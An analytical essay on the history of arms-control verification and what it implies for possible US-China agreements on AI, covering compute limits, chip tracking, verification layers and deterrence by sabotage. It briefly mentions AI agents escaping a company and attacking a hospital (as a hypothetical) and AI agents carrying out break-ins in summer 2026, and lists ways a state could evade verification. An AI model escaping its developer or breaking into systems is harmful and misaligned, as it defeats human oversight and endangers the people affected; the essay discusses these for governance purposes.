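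Iraq exposed a bigger gap. The IAEA was checking the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but it also needed to look for what Iraq had left out. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the declared material and found it all there, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in places it had not declared, including buildings at the same site the inspectors were visiting. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

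In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. They can also take dust samples, since a few particles may reveal what a plant has been making. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

Better detection had already worked in North Korea. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the inspectors asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No government found a response that was both strong enough to stop the programme and safe enough to use.

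Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built the bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Safeguards alone don't explain why the number stayed lower. American and Soviet security guarantees gave many allies less reason to want a bomb, and both superpowers pressured countries that considered building one.

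The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were small and moved around on trucks, so satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed that inspectors should be able to go anywhere at any time, but decided it could not accept this when it realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans proposed a narrower solution, with continuous access to only one production site. They devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

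Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in 2019, also complaining that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. In the formula, L has to include the time between discovering a breach and acting on it, which in this case was at least as long as the breach may have stayed secret.

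The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its staff watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Chemical companies had pressed for limits on these visits to protect their trade secrets.

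Undeclared stockpiles are much harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after the country joined. Other members suspended Syria's vote in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting to survive. Britain blamed Russia, which had declared its stocks destroyed, for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

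**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. While serving as one of the treaty's three depositaries, the Soviet Union built up a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious but had no proof, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

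At the payoffs used above, cooperation with a 17-year delay requires a δ of 0.96, so the convention gave a determined government little reason to stop. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' secrets. If that was right, the draft failed on both sides of the trade-off. Inspection is difficult because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and the germs can be regrown from a tiny sample.

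### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's new "exotic" ones. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the limits.

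New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, Washington was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant maintains that February began the first period since the 1970s in which the two countries have had no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations on nuclear limits. A few older agreements survive, but they are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, not to limit arsenals.

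The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors could check under New START. Both countries have missiles with room for more warheads, so either could enlarge its deployed force without building new missiles, and the other would have to guess by how much.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no talks on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same statement about nuclear war 41 years earlier. Reagan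 and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years after their statement, so such a declaration can lead to a treaty, but Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the new one.

A three-way treaty would be difficult because the arsenals are so unequal. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, while an equal limit of 600 would require the other two to scrap most of theirs. Under unequal limits, China would have to accept permanent inferiority. Russia also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, its spokesman said in October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

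### Do treaties ban only what states no longer want?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail, because the hostility that makes states want weapons also prevents them from agreeing to give those weapons up. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, adopts his argument. It doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical, and complains that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

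Gray's view has a good deal of support. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty required the United States to give up almost nothing. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, and the treaty did not stop it. Syria kept using chemical weapons because it found them useful against rebels. SALT I capped missile launchers, and both superpowers then put several warheads on each missile, which the agreement allowed. Gray's view also fits the poor average record of security treaties that Hoffman and colleagues found.

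The INF Treaty is difficult to explain as a case of states giving up weapons they no longer wanted. The Soviet Union had started to deploy its SS-20 missiles only in 1976, and the American Pershing II had reached Europe in 1983. Both governments had fought hard to deploy these modern weapons, yet they destroyed them. It probably helped that each side kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The superpowers didn't stop wanting long-range missiles between 1964 and 1972 either. They refused to limit them in 1964 but agreed to in 1972 because they had become better able to check compliance.

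States sign arms control treaties for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, all of which Nixon's negotiators pursued in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their own dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that description, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to everyone else. Such a treaty lasts, even though many states might well want what it bans, partly because powerful states have an interest in enforcing it.

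Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says only that verified agreements "arguably" stopped the arms race from getting worse. The record doesn't support a much stronger claim, because nobody can observe what would have happened without treaties.

Even a ban on an unwanted weapon can be useful. A government may build a weapon it doesn't want because it suspects that a rival is building one, and inspection can remove that suspicion. West Germany saw some benefit in safeguards because inspectors could show Moscow that the West Germans were not secretly making a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Iraq had no banned weapons left in 2003, but its leader did not think he could survive proving it.

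## Agreements between states on AI

In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on the AI it develops, and neither has yet asked the other to prove anything about AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials on 20 September. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, and afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"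 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them.

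Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never carry out a major military action without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

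Bessent's version covers far more decisions, and it leaves open whether a person must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a precise rule would be difficult to monitor, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds looks much the same from outside as one who has thought about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.

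The incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents that had escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might suspect the American government, and a prompt warning could persuade it otherwise. The convention that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a good model for the missing details. It requires a state to report a nuclear accident if radiation may cross a border, and it lists what the report must contain. But a channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

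Two governments can agree to warn each other about AI accidents much more easily than they can agree to limit AI. Both lose if they blunder into a conflict, so each has reason to keep a channel open for warnings, even if it would sometimes prefer to hide an embarrassing accident. A limit would require each to give up something it wants while the other might be cheating.

### What a limit would have to check

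Suppose the two governments did agree to ban training runs above a certain size. Developers measure size in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. An H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second during training. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by cooling and other equipment. The table shows how long different numbers of these chips would take to complete training runs of two sizes.

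| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Stricter limits on the computation used to train AI are harder to check, because breaking them takes fewer chips. The largest known training runs passed 10²⁶ operations in early 2025. Breaking a limit at that level within a year would take about 8,000 chips and as much electricity as 9,000 American homes use. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ in the same time would take only about 80 chips, which would fit in a large room.

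Chips are the easiest place to start, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. They would also have to find the chips already in use. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to exceed the 10²⁶ limit within a year.

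Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see their cooling equipment and power lines. But the same chips can either answer customers' questions or train a banned model, so inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips had computed.

Under a rule about testing models before release, someone would still have to confirm that the model in use is the one the inspectors tested. The rule would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one most of the agents in the July break-in ran on.

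### Proposals for verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people. The table lists the main methods and the weakness in each that a cheat would be most likely to exploit.

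| Method | What it could detect | What nobody has shown | How a cheat could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Unapproved or unreported work | That they would survive attack by a state that owns the chips | Use older chips, or make its own |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic typical of a large training run | That inspectors can read the traffic without learning secrets | Train in ways that need little traffic |
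| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Activity that differs from what the operator declared | That they can reliably tell training from ordinary use | Make training resemble ordinary use |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden sites and false records | That staff in a repressive state would dare to talk | Keep the secret team small |

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that inspectors could also check an operator's records by repeating part of the training. The chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep the data and settings used. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results matched the fingerprints, those segments of the record were accurate.

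Inspectors can detect a false record without repeating all of it. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors repeat n of them chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% of the record is false, repeating 300 segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. But the method works only on chips that inspectors know about.

Baker and colleagues rely on several layers of verification, so that a state that cheats has to defeat all of them. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of exposing a breach within a year, together they would have a 95% chance. But a hidden site has no monitoring devices, so only the three layers that depend on people can help. Together they would have a 78% chance of exposing the site within a year, which would be excellent for an ordinary arms limit. If the finished model would give the cheating state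 a permanent lead, however, other states have to find the site before training ends, and the chance of doing so during a three-month training run is only about 32%.

Progress in training methods makes limits on computing power harder to enforce. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, which amounts to a tenfold drop in about 27 months. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and violators could hide their training in smaller and smaller sites. Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a training method, DiLoCo, that matched ordinary training in their tests with 500 times less communication between groups of chips. Such methods make it easier to spread a training run across several buildings.

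Distrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip the company sold there, and Nvidia denied there were any. A security feature that reports to inspectors could look much like a backdoor. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

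The best way to verify an agreement is with a device that confirms compliance and reveals nothing else, like the missile sensor the Americans devised for the INF Treaty. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI this way, but they acknowledge that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Rival states could work on these technologies together before agreeing on any limit, since the Singapore Consensus counts some of this research as safe to share.

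### How far AI resembles nuclear material

The computing power used to build an AI model has much in common with enriched uranium. Only a few factories can make the best chips, large numbers of them cost billions of dollars, and inspectors can count them. Suppliers can also refuse to sell to a country that rejects inspection.

A lasting threshold is harder to set for computing power than for uranium. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep the same figure for decades, but the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Chips also have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium. An inspector in a data centre may be close to the secrets of banks, hospitals and the army, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the rest of the country.

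The comparison with nuclear material fails almost completely once a developer has trained a model, because a thief can copy the model's weights, unlike plutonium, onto a few disks and run them with a small fraction of the chips that training required. A trained model is more like a germ that a laboratory can regrow from a tiny sample. Inspection therefore has the best chance of working before and during training, so it is urgent for states to agree on limits before a dangerous model exists.

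### An agency with inspectors

Many people have suggested an "IAEA for AI". In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a version that would inspect governments rather than companies. An international organisation would set standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

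Certification would give countries a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. It would also let each government keep foreign inspectors away from its companies' secrets. But it depends on every regulator being honest about its own country's leading companies, and the most important cheat might be the government. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, operated with Moscow's knowledge. One possible response is to use certification for ordinary commercial AI and direct checks, of the kind Baker and colleagues describe, for the few largest data centres.

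The threat to withhold chips also depends on the countries that make them. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, signed it. The group's purpose is to secure its members' supplies, and it has not offered chips in exchange for inspection.

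### A treaty to halt development

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

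The draft would require owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to put them in monitored sites. This threshold makes sense because, according to the earlier table, 16 chips would need five years to reach the banned size. Anyone cheating would have to hide many more chips than the draft lets people keep unmonitored.

That protection would not last if training kept becoming more efficient. Ten years from now, at Epoch AI's rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes more than 10²⁸ today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would have to police research as well as machines, including mathematics that a few people can do on a whiteboard. The research ban is the draft's greatest weakness, because it makes the treaty more intrusive and easier to evade.

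MIRI can reply that efficiency improved so quickly because companies spent billions of dollars on experiments that the treaty would end. Progress would probably slow a great deal if researchers could no longer test their ideas at scale or be paid well to develop them, though no one knows exactly how much. MIRI expects that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, and recognises that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

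Whether states should adopt a treaty halting AI development depends mostly on how likely disaster is without one. A halt would delay medicines and other benefits, so a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might reasonably reject a treaty that a government putting it at 50% would consider well worth the delay.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty, because no great power would let another gain overwhelming dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close could corrupt the training run with a cyberattack, cut power to the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. Knowing this, neither state would try to gain such dominance. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured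 destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

A state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is only as believable as its willingness to risk war. Suppose the state would lose 100 if its rival gained lasting dominance, and 200 in a war. If sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war, the expected loss from war is 20. The state will carry out sabotage that stops the project only if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of bringing dominance. If sabotage would only delay the project and halve that chance, the threshold rises to 40%.

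A government deciding whether to build powerful AI cannot see how dangerous its rival thinks the project is. It may carry on because it thinks the rival is unconcerned, or the rival may panic and attack a harmless project. A nuclear power whose missiles can survive an attack can wait and retaliate, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so governments have a reason to act early. A developer could also keep copies of its work in several places, so that an attack would set it back only a few weeks.

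Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to reduce these dangers by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. Their case is strongest if the alternative is no restraint at all, since states will spy on and sabotage dangerous projects even without an explicit strategy of doing so. Deterrence might also make inspection more attractive, because rivals would be less likely to attack a state that could show its project was harmless. But deterrence cannot help with a danger that both governments underestimate.

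### Where governments stand

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, 2026, in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yet after the Shenzhen meeting Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). He seems to object to an international authority more than to any deal with Beijing. But he has also said that whoever wins the AI race wins, a view that is hard to reconcile with a limit that would slow the country in front.

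China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and says that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for a UN-centred system on the grounds that AI crosses borders too easily for national rules to contain it. The UN decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect a data centre or penalise a state. China's position would be more persuasive if Beijing said what inspections it would accept.

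Chinese officials also worry about who would benefit from restrictions. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned in September against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). An equal limit on everyone's next model would leave today's leaders with the best existing ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar inequality, but promised states without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power in return. An AI treaty would probably need a comparable offer, such as access to safe models or to chips for approved uses.

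Other critics fear that enforcement would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that confining powerful AI to a few approved organisations would have this effect. An agency that could switch off chips anywhere would be an obvious target for a government that wanted to dominate others, and Baker and colleagues say that verification needs safeguards against this. But an unrestricted race might concentrate power even more, since its winner would not answer to any agency. The risk is therefore a better reason to divide control of the enforcement system among rivals than to go without one.

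Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House regard international agreement on AI as deadlocked. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry internationally when it can regulate at home, China rejects intrusive verification, and smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. They think only a crisis is likely to change this, and recommend that governments draft treaties, prepare emergency powers and establish contacts between experts in advance. They cite Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, which both led to new international rules.

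Events since the paper appeared in March give this view some support. After AI agents carried out break-ins over the summer, the two governments set up an incident channel but did not limit anything. It is hard to know whether the break-ins led to the channel. A small crisis may produce only better warnings, and one large enough to produce a limit might do irreparable damage, so it makes sense to prepare for a crisis but not to wait for one.

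British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them limits how fast capabilities grow. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, where Trump and Xi may also hold their fourth meeting of the year. But according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin with private talks. One official described the plan as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could agree on common tests, but without the United States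 and China it would have no authority over most of the companies whose models it wanted to test.
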